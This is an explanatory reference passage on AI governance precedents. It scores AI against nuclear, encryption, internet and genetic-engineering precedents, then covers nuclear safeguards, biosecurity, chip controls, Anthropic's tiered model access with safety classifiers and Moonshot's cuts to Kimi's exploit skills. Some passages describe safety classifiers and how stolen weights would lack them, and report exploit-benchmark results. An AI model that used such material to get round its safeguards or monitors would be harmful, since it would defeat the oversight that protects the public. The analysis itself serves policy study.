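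Hardware is also a smaller obstacle than it looks. The largest open-weight models need servers, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Developers can also make up for a weaker model by using more computing when it runs, for example by having it attempt a problem many times. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that, for this reason, the computing used in training no longer determines what a frontier system can do.

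The answer is therefore "yes" for someone who wants to build a frontier model and "no" for someone willing to download one that is a few months old. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, splits the cell the same way, coding the barriers as high at the frontier and lower for copying and using existing capabilities. This stretches Vermeer's wording a little, because a person who downloads a model isn't competing to develop one, but controlling a dangerous capability depends on who can get it.

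The last row divides in a similar way. A closed frontier model runs in data centres full of scarce chips, so its physical assets are controllable, at least in principle. Once a model is on thousands of private machines, its physical assets mostly aren't controllable.

### A worked score

The following example is this reference's own, as Vermeer's report gives no scores. It compares each precedent with two profiles of AI. A closed frontier model is "yes" on all four rows, while a downloaded open-weight model is "yes" for risk and dual use and "no" for barriers and physical assets. A precedent scores one point for each row on which it matches the profile. The internet's barriers are "decreasing", which scores half a point against either profile.

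| Precedent | Closed frontier model | Downloaded open-weight model | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Internet | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Encryption products | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Genetic engineering, as Vermeer coded it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Genetic engineering, recoded as dual-use | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Nuclear technology matches the closed model perfectly and the open-weight model poorly, while the reverse is true of encryption. So people who argue over whether AI is like the bomb or like encryption software may have different models in mind. The same model can even fit both descriptions at different times, since a developer can turn a closed model into an open-weight one by publishing its weights.

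Genetic engineering is not the best match under either coding. But once it counts as dual-use, it scores 3 in both cases, which is the highest worst-case score. That makes it somewhat useful to a government that can't tell whether the most dangerous models will stay closed.

The matrix's four yes-or-no questions are too coarse to pick out an institution, even when a technology matches a precedent on all of them. Vermeer remarks in a footnote that the features of the nuclear scenario could also describe automated vehicles. Driverless cars would then match nuclear technology on all four rows, yet hardly anyone wants the IAEA to inspect them.

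### Encryption controls, the closest match for open weights

A high score identifies a history worth studying, but it doesn't by itself justify copying the institution, because the score measures how similar the technologies are and not how well the policy worked. For example, encryption matches open-weight models on every row, yet it is the only one of the four precedents that Vermeer warns against.

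Until the 1970s the US government was almost the only American user of strong encryption. Then businesses began to send valuable data between computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that its targets would adopt this technology.

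The NSA first tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then turned to the rules on arms exports. After the secretary of a professional engineering society received notice that a cryptography symposium would break these rules, the press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

In 1979 the agency discussed the problem in public for the first time. Working with the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, it reached an understanding with academics that the government had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research, within limits. Vermeer credits this agreement for the early success of the controls.

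It didn't last. Over the next two decades, banks, online shops and hospitals came to depend on encryption, while the government still treated products with strong encryption as munitions. Companies could generally export a product only if its encryption was weak or if it kept a spare key for the authorities, known as key escrow. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for phones and computers with a spare key built in, but civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it and the plan failed. Businesses felt shut out of decisions that were costing them sales.

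In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The same year a federal court in California ruled, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Bernstein had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student. Most of the controls were gone within a few years.

Vermeer describes four outcomes. The controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and they were probably the people who worried the NSA most. American software companies seem to have lost business to foreign rivals. Many people lost trust in the government, especially in the NSA.

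The fourth outcome was worse security at home. The restrictions slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States, and engineers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards so that companies could sell their products abroad. These options remained in software after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using them. In 2023 other researchers traced a flaw in a radio standard for police and emergency services to the same practice.

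Vermeer draws two warnings for AI from this history. Policymakers should be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights, and they should avoid policies that set national security against economic strength. Both warnings apply to open-weight models. A ban on sharing weights might face the same free-speech objections in American courts, and companies with products built on open-weight models would fight it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

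But encryption and open weights match less closely than a score of 4 out of 4 suggests. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption software at home from a published paper, but nobody can train a near-frontier model that way. Every powerful open-weight model starts in a data centre, with a company that decides whether to release it, so governments have an opportunity to act before release that they never had with encryption. Vermeer thinks the security risks from spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people now fear from AI. If so, a control that only delays the spread of a dangerous model could still be worthwhile, because a few months might be enough to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

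Genetic engineering, Vermeer's preferred alternative, is also an imperfect match for AI. In Vermeer's table, it has physical assets that regulators can control, whereas downloaded models have none. Biologists in the 1970s were a small community that largely agreed on the dangers. Vermeer admits that consensus on some AI activities may be impossible to reach, and points out that many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it.

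### Weights and borderline codings

The worked score weights all four rows equally, but other weights would not displace either first-place precedent. Nuclear technology matches the closed model on every row and encryption matches the open-weight model on every row, so each ranks first or ties for first for its model, whatever the weights.

Weights do affect the lower places. Doubling the weight of risk lifts encryption and genetic engineering to 3 for the closed model, ahead of the internet at 2.5. Weights can also decide which precedent has the highest worst-case score. Under Vermeer's coding, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering tie at 2. If dual use counts double, only nuclear technology and encryption rise to 3. If barriers and physical assets count double instead, only genetic engineering does.

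Recoding genetic engineering as dual-use nearly removes this sensitivity to the weights. In their worst cases, nuclear technology and encryption both fail to match AI on barriers and physical assets. Genetic engineering, once recoded, fails on only one of the two, so its worst-case score can't be lower than theirs under any weights. The result therefore depends more on one disputed cell in a footnoted column than on the weights.

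The matrix may also double count hardware, which decides two of its four rows. Barriers to frontier AI are high largely because advanced chips are expensive and scarce, and the same chips are the main physical asset that governments can control. Merging the two rows would leave three and bring the scores for nuclear technology and encryption closer together.

How the analyst codes AI matters even more. If the analyst codes the barriers to building advanced AI as "decreasing over time", which the evidence from 2026 could support, the internet matches on that row and the other three precedents get half a point each. For a closed model, nuclear technology still leads with 3.5, followed by the internet with 3 and encryption and genetic engineering with 2.5 each. If barriers count double, nuclear technology and the internet tie at 4.

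Very large open-weight models, the ones closest to the frontier, are another borderline case. They are free to download but run only on expensive servers, which governments might be able to track. If these models are coded "no" for barriers and "yes" for physical assets, then nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering all score 3 on Vermeer's coding. If genetic engineering is recoded as dual-use, it scores 4, which makes it a perfect match, though it had not been the best match before.

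### Missing rows

The four rows leave out several features of AI that often come up in debates about its governance. The table below adds four of them, again as this reference's own illustration. Some of the answers, such as those on speed, are open to dispute.

| Added characteristic | AI | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies lead development | Yes | No | Yes, from the mid-1990s | Yes, by the 1990s | No, in 1975 |
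| Experts broadly agree on the level of risk | No | Yes | Yes, that it was low | No | Yes |
| The leading products change within a year | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The technology can act on its own | Yes | No | No | No | No |

With eight rows, the ranking for a closed frontier model changes. The internet comes first with 4.5 points, nuclear technology and encryption have 4 each, and genetic engineering has 2, or 3 if it is dual-use. Nuclear technology matched all four original rows but matches none of the four new ones. For an open-weight model, encryption still leads with 6 points.

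The internet gets its two points from private ownership and speed, but it differs from AI on risk, which most people would consider more important than either. Its score is therefore a weak argument for governing frontier models like websites. The example shows how much the choice of rows affects the result. Anyone who wants a particular precedent to win can probably find a few reasonable-sounding characteristics that favour it, so it is better to settle the list before filling in the cells.

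All four precedents score zero on the last row because none involves a technology that can pursue tasks on its own, though a modified microbe can at least reproduce and spread. Adding the row therefore doesn't change the ranking, but it lowers each score as a share of the maximum. The lower shares are useful because a ranking always puts some precedent first, even when none of them fits well.

### Would a second coder agree?

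Social scientists who use judgement to sort material into categories usually ask a second person to code some of the same material independently. If the two often disagree, the categories are too vague or the judgements too personal. The published comparisons of AI with its precedents appear to lack this check. Vermeer was the sole author of the RAND report and mentions no second coder. Dasdan labels the eight-row matrix "the author's qualitative assessment".

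Ansari shows how such scoring can be done, though on a different subject. The paper rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI systems while they run, on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. A second rater scored seven of them, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five and were one point apart on the other two.

The raters agreed on five of the seven items, or 71%, but they would have agreed on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.53, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 39% of the items by chance. A version that penalizes near misses less gives 0.74. With only seven items,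 neither figure is precise, and Ansari warns against reading much into them.

Most of Vermeer's cells are yes-or-no, which leaves no room for near misses, so the stricter version would apply. At least three of the sixteen cells look open to challenge: the internet's "no" on risk, encryption's "no" on physical assets, and genetic engineering's "no" on dual use. Changing the first to "yes" would raise the internet's score for a closed model from 2.5 to 3.5, within half a point of nuclear technology's.

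A second coder needs written definitions. Each column should also carry a date, because many of the disagreements would probably be about which decade the coders had in mind. On private ownership, for instance, Vermeer writes that private actors lead the development of genetic engineering. This fairly describes much gene editing today, but university scientists led the recombinant DNA work that brought about the Asilomar conference.

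### Other formats

Dasdan's matrix compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to judge whether AI would be harder to control by treaty. It includes several rows that Vermeer's lacks. One covers whether a technology brings shame or prestige. Chemical weapons carry a strong taboo, but countries are proud to lead in AI. Another covers substitutes. An army that gives up poison gas still has conventional weapons, whereas Dasdan sees no close substitute for AI. Most cells contain a short phrase instead of a yes or no, which makes them harder to add up and easier to dispute. Dasdan concludes that conditions for AI are less favourable on most of the eight rows. The row on time is the least certain, as Dasdan acknowledges, because it compares the decades past treaties took with a guess about how long governments have for AI.

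*Analysis of key AI analogies* (Kohler, 2024) lists similarities and differences separately for each of seven comparisons (aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission) instead of using a common set of rows. These lists can include points that a short table would leave out. For example, Kohler notes that climate scientists study a planetary system and publish projections to 2100, while AI researchers mostly study individual products and national AI strategies rarely look more than ten years ahead. This difference is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the IPCC, and no row in Vermeer's table covers it.

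Paired lists can't be compared with each other. In *Analysis of key AI analogies*, the entry for electricity has two similarities and seven differences, and the one for nuclear fission has five of each. These counts don't show that AI is more like fission, because Kohler selected the points separately for each analogy. Several of the seven analogies, such as aliens and the neocortex, also have no institutions to borrow from. Kohler doesn't claim to rank them, and argues that no precedent would closely match AI across the fifty or more dimensions that matter for governance. Paired lists work best as a first step, to collect candidate rows for a matrix.

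In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology as a guide to catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution as a guide to changes in work and the economy, and the computing revolutions since the 1970s as a guide to how AI will spread. The nuclear comparison leads to proposals for safety cases, outside audits, incident reporting and export controls, while the industrial one leads to proposals for retraining, wage insurance and competition policy.

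This is close to choosing a precedent for each governance function, and it avoids pointlessly ranking nuclear weapons against steam engines. But the lenses cover different subjects, so they can't contradict each other, and none has a rival. Makrehchi doesn't ask whether aviation or medicine would be a better guide to catastrophic risk than nuclear technology, despite giving a reason to doubt the nuclear lens by writing that AI has "far lower barriers to entry" and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

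The paper's comparison of computing revolutions provides some evidence for a row on speed. Personal computers had reached about 10% of the world's population by the mid-1990s, nearly two decades after they first went on sale. The internet took about 25 years to reach half the world. Generative AI had hundreds of millions of users within a year or two. Makrehchi also finds that in each wave many people could use the technology but a few firms controlled its production. This fits the evidence that AI's barriers to entry are low for users and high for frontier developers.

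Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies, which could help keep a matrix up to date. One is whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress. If they no longer did, the closed frontier model would lose its "yes" for barriers, and perhaps for physical assets too. Its profile would then be the same as a downloaded model's, and encryption would replace nuclear technology as the closest match.

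## Nuclear or biotechnology precedents for dual-use hazards

Nuclear technology and genetic engineering both scored fairly well in the feature matrix, for different reasons. The choice between them as precedents also depends on how well their controls kept a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the materials a bomb needs. Biology has no single such scarce material, so scientists and governments restricted experiments, laboratories and, later, DNA orders.

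### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

Making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes large, specialised plants. IAEA safeguards track this material through a country's nuclear industry. A state under full safeguards gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that handle it, then reports each receipt, shipment and loss.

Plant operators keep accounts of the material, much as a bank does with money. At regular intervals they measure everything on site and calculate what is missing:

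material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors then check the accounts by counting and weighing items, sending samples to a laboratory, and leaving cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The IAEA also has to decide how large a loss matters. Its "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it still needs enrichment. Some critics think 8 kilograms is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained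 about 6.

At very large plants, ordinary measurement error can exceed these amounts. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with a 5% false alarm rate, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

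Export controls cover nuclear equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and sell the most sensitive ones only to buyers that accept safeguards. Until 1992 the lists left out most ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools.

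### Iraq, North Korea and the Khan network

The suppliers added those goods because of Iraq. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year without finding anything wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium at other sites, and had done secret nuclear work in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. In 1990 Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections.

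Until then, the accounts for the declared material had been in order, but they could not reveal a second programme that Iraq had not declared. The IAEA responded by swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material and, in 1997, by adopting the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States have to accept the protocol separately.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because safeguards detected the violation but the governments that were warned could not agree on anything that stopped it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's laboratory analysis showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country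 to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Export controls failed most badly against Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had parts manufactured in countries with weak export controls.

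Even so, far fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than people expected. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them within a decade or so. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Safeguards helped, but alliances, cost and political pressure also discouraged states from building the bomb. Vermeer cites research suggesting that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it produced much of today's system for limiting that spread.

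### From Asilomar to DNA screening

In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Some researchers called it sensational, but Vermeer cites an account by Paul Berg, who led the appeal, that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it.

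The 1976 National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines specified two kinds of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels. The lowest required ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required sealed facilities with airlocks and treatment of everything that left the building. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the guidelines allowed no more than one in 100 million of these bacteria to preserve the inserted DNA under natural conditions. The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments outright. As evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

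The guidelines' main purpose was to prevent accidents, although they are often cited as a precedent for controlling misuse. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. Since 1987 member states have been supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks.

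The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and experts abroad were still arguing about the cause when President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

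Later biological controls target misuse more directly. The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories must register to hold them, and the government checks the backgrounds of staff who handle them. Companies that make DNA to order began to coordinate how they screen orders in 2009. They check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Screening was voluntary at first, and not every supplier took part.

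Biologists can now build some viruses from their genetic sequences, without a sample of the virus. In research published in 2018, a Canadian team reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. The team had a legitimate purpose, but the experiment showed that locking up samples isn't enough to prevent people from obtaining dangerous viruses.

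That same year a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. He had used CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, on embryos to make them resistant to HIV. This broke Chinese rules, and he went to prison for three years. Other researchers had known about the project but had not stopped it. Scientists called for a global moratorium, as they had in 1974, but this time many leading researchers opposed it. Vermeer attributes the disagreement partly to ethics. In the 1970s, by contrast, scientists had mostly argued about safety, which experiments could help to settle.

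### Who broke the agreements, and who found out

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five international agreements and one or more cases of non-compliance with each.

| Agreement | How members check on each other | Main case of non-compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Inspections; the board can report a state to the Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear programme | Sanctions, then a deal in 2015; the United States left it in 2018 |
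| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | Unresolved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, plus inspections at short notice that a state can't refuse | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Syria lost some of its rights as a member in 2021; Russia shielded it in the Security Council |
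| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Exchange of information; no inspections | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members worked around it, as they can't expel a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Self-reporting; no inspections | The Soviet weapons programme | Defectors revealed it in 1989 and 1992 |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The contrast between the chemical and biological conventions supports this, and so does the Soviet programme, which stayed secret for well over a decade. Governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention, but the United States rejected the proposal in 2001, arguing that a cheating state could still hide its work in undeclared facilities. American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets, and AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

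The study's cases give less support to the idea that inspectors catch cheats. An exiled Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret sites in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. The study doesn't cover Iraq before 1991, where inspectors were at work but missed the nuclear weapons programme. North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a violation themselves, but they had unusually revealing samples. An AI agreement should therefore protect whistleblowers and use national intelligence as well as inspections.

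Enforcement was weak throughout. The IAEA and its chemical counterpart can report a violation, but sanctions depend on the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Consensus rules similarly blocked decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Inspectors can also lose access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

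All five cases involve governments breaking promises to other governments, so they offer little guidance on criminals who rent access to an AI model or companies that publish a model's weights. The chemical convention is the most relevant because its inspectors also visit private factories. A plant that makes certain common chemicals must declare its output if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year, and can be inspected if it exceeds 200 tonnes.

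### Copies, holders and leaks

The two precedents differ most in what happens when something escapes. The table compares them with AI in its two main forms.

| | Nuclear material | Biological hazards | Closed AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What controls apply to | Material and the equipment to make it | Experiments, pathogens, staff and DNA orders | Chips, weights and customers' access | The developer's decision to release |
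| Does it copy itself? | No | Yes | No, but a thief can copy it | No, but anyone can copy it |
| Who holds it? | Governments and licensed operators | Thousands of laboratories, hospitals and companies | A few companies | Anyone |
| Can others detect misuse? | Often at declared sites, rarely at hidden ones | Seldom before people fall ill | Partly, from the company's records | Rarely |
| Can anyone reverse a leak? | Sometimes | Sometimes, if they act quickly | Only while the copies are few | No |

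Material accounting works for uranium because stealing 25 kilograms reduces the stock by 25 kilograms. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing from the inventory. Biologists have long had this problem, because a thief can take an invisible trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere while the laboratory's inventory still looks correct.

Biosecurity rules therefore concentrate on people and access more than on quantities. The same approach seems right for model weights, but it depends on trusting insiders. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army biodefence laboratory.

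Some nuclear and biological leaks have been reversed. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had left in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, and health officials contained the outbreak by tracing and quarantining contacts. By contrast, nobody can collect all the copies of a popular open-weight model or wait for them to disappear. The best remaining defence is to make society less vulnerable, for example by fixing software flaws the model can exploit.

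### AI chips as fissile material

If weights are too easy to copy, governments could instead control the chips needed to produce them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training AI models to enriching uranium in detail. Enrichment plants can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far they enrich the uranium, and data centres can train models below or above some level of dangerous capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both need an input that few suppliers can make. The paper suggests that governments could give advanced chips unique identifiers, as they do with containers of uranium, and track them from the factory to the data centre.

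They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The input is data, which nobody can ration as they can uranium. Inspectors can also infer much more from a stock of highly enriched uranium, which has few uses, than from a very capable model, which has many.

The difference also affects which quantity should trigger concern. Sastry and colleagues mention a possible regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training one model. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of a leading chip in 2023, and training uses 40% of this capacity. A developer would then need about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold in 100 days, or a tenth as many to reach it in 1,000 days. Inspectors would therefore have to track both the number of chips and how long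 they run, much as nuclear analysts estimate a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram figure for decades. The equivalent threshold for AI changes whenever chips or algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least annually. Even then, they expect hardware controls to become less effective as more capabilities come within reach of ordinary computers. On this view, controlling chips mostly affects when a capability spreads and who gets it first.

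Detection is also harder, because chips emit no radiation that customs officers could detect. An inspector who finds a large data centre must still learn what its chips are doing, and Sastry and colleagues think states would probably consider it too intrusive to monitor the computations with the methods available in 2024.

The most serious weakness of the nuclear comparison is that model weights can be released. Nuclear designs have leaked repeatedly, but a design alone is rarely enough to produce a bomb. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network but lacked the factories and skilled engineers to use them, and it had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003. Model weights are much closer to a finished product. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a person with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can skip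 training, the step that chip controls are meant to block.

Chip controls can still be useful because they apply before the weights exist. Some proposals also copy the incentives of nuclear export controls. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict chips for countries that stay out. Countries outside the agreement may object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, that it locks in the leaders' advantage.

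### Tiered access to Anthropic's Mythos models

Biosafety rules require stricter precautions for more dangerous work, and AI companies have begun to do something similar. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, which were identical except for their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The public got Fable 5, which passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

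The filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor users' requests and the model's responses. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a biology request that triggers a classifier goes to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of the subject. The company accepted that this would also block some harmless work, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

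The US government soon adopted the same distinction, evidently caring more about who used a model than about how many filters it had. After an export-control decision took both models offline that June, it allowed the less restricted one back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders after two weeks of negotiations, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

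In October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with a Cyber Verification Program of three tiers: *Defense Access*, *Red Team Access* and *Specialized Access*. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that all three include Mythos 5.1, while the models open to everyone block most cybersecurity work. *Defense Access* covers tasks such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. *Red Team Access*, for people who test defences by attacking them, is open only to organisations. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security, and everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

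Anthropic has since widened access. It released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in security and the life sciences on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By the end of the month, verified US public-sector security teams could use it too, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

These tiers resemble the select agent rules and DNA screening more than the four containment levels of 1976. The NIH set those levels according to the experiment, assuming that the scientist meant well. Anthropic bases its precautions mainly on who the customer is, because the same request to find a flaw in a program can come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic can also monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access, while a DNA supplier can't track its product after delivery.

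The comparison has two weak points. First, in the 1970s a public agency wrote the rules and could withdraw funding from laboratories that ignored them, whereas Anthropic sets its own rules and earns money from the customers it approves. Second, the classifiers run on the company's servers, separately from the model. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers, so the system depends on keeping the weights secure.

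### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer of open-weight models can't check its users, so it has to build any protection into the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in early November 2026. It had reason to, because NIST, the US standards agency, had reported that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) when British and American government testers examined it.

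Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising during training, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

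To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to take control of the program, with the usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

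| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s are the natural comparison, since any that escaped also carried their protection with them. The NIH required that at most one in 100 million keep the inserted DNA alive, whereas the model still solved about four in five tasks after the cuts. Anyone with the weights can also try to retrain the missing skills.

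Moonshot's more modest stated aim was to keep an open-weight model from extending the limits of what attackers could do. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The scores fit this aim fairly well, since K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on the test with the cuts and would have beaten it without them. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for instance when they check old code that nobody has reviewed.

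Filtering may work better for hazards other than hacking. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is more specialised, so a developer could probably remove more of it without harming the rest of the model. The Kimi test covered only hacking, so it can't settle this.

### Matching precedents to AI hazards

The nuclear precedent is better for preventing secret large-scale training by a state or a company. Such training still needs many scarce chips, which governments can count and restrict the sale of. Iraq's example is a reason to look for undeclared data centres from the start instead of only checking declared ones. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a government can hide when others rely on its word.

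Biotechnology is the better guide for misuse by customers of a closed model, because a company that screens users and requests does much the same job as a DNA supplier. The main lesson is that screening needs to cover the whole industry, because a malicious customer can otherwise go to a supplier that doesn't check. Voluntary access tiers at one AI company therefore protect the public only as long as its competitors' models are weaker or similarly guarded.

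Biosecurity is a more useful precedent than nuclear material accounting for preventing the theft of model weights, since it relies on vetting people and limiting access. Nuclear experience offers lessons in physical security and in treating insiders as a possible threat.

Neither precedent offers much help once a dangerous model is openly available. Biotechnology at least suggests weakening the model before release, and delaying release if that fails. The 1974 moratorium shows that a research community can agree to wait, but that community was small, faced little commercial pressure and paused for only months. AI developers in 2026 are in a much less favourable position, and the gene-edited babies of 2018 show that one determined person can ignore a norm even when colleagues know of the violation.

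Biological controls are a precedent for AI governance, and they can also reduce the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. That person would still need DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Screening DNA orders can stop them whether their advice came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

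## Arms control or climate-style assessment for frontier AI risk

Chip controls and customer screening apply only within one country's borders unless other governments adopt them too. Governments that want a common approach could start by negotiating limits, as the nuclear powers eventually did. Or they could first build a shared account of the risks, as the IPCC has done for climate change, and negotiate later. The order matters because both processes have usually taken years, while leading AI models change within months.

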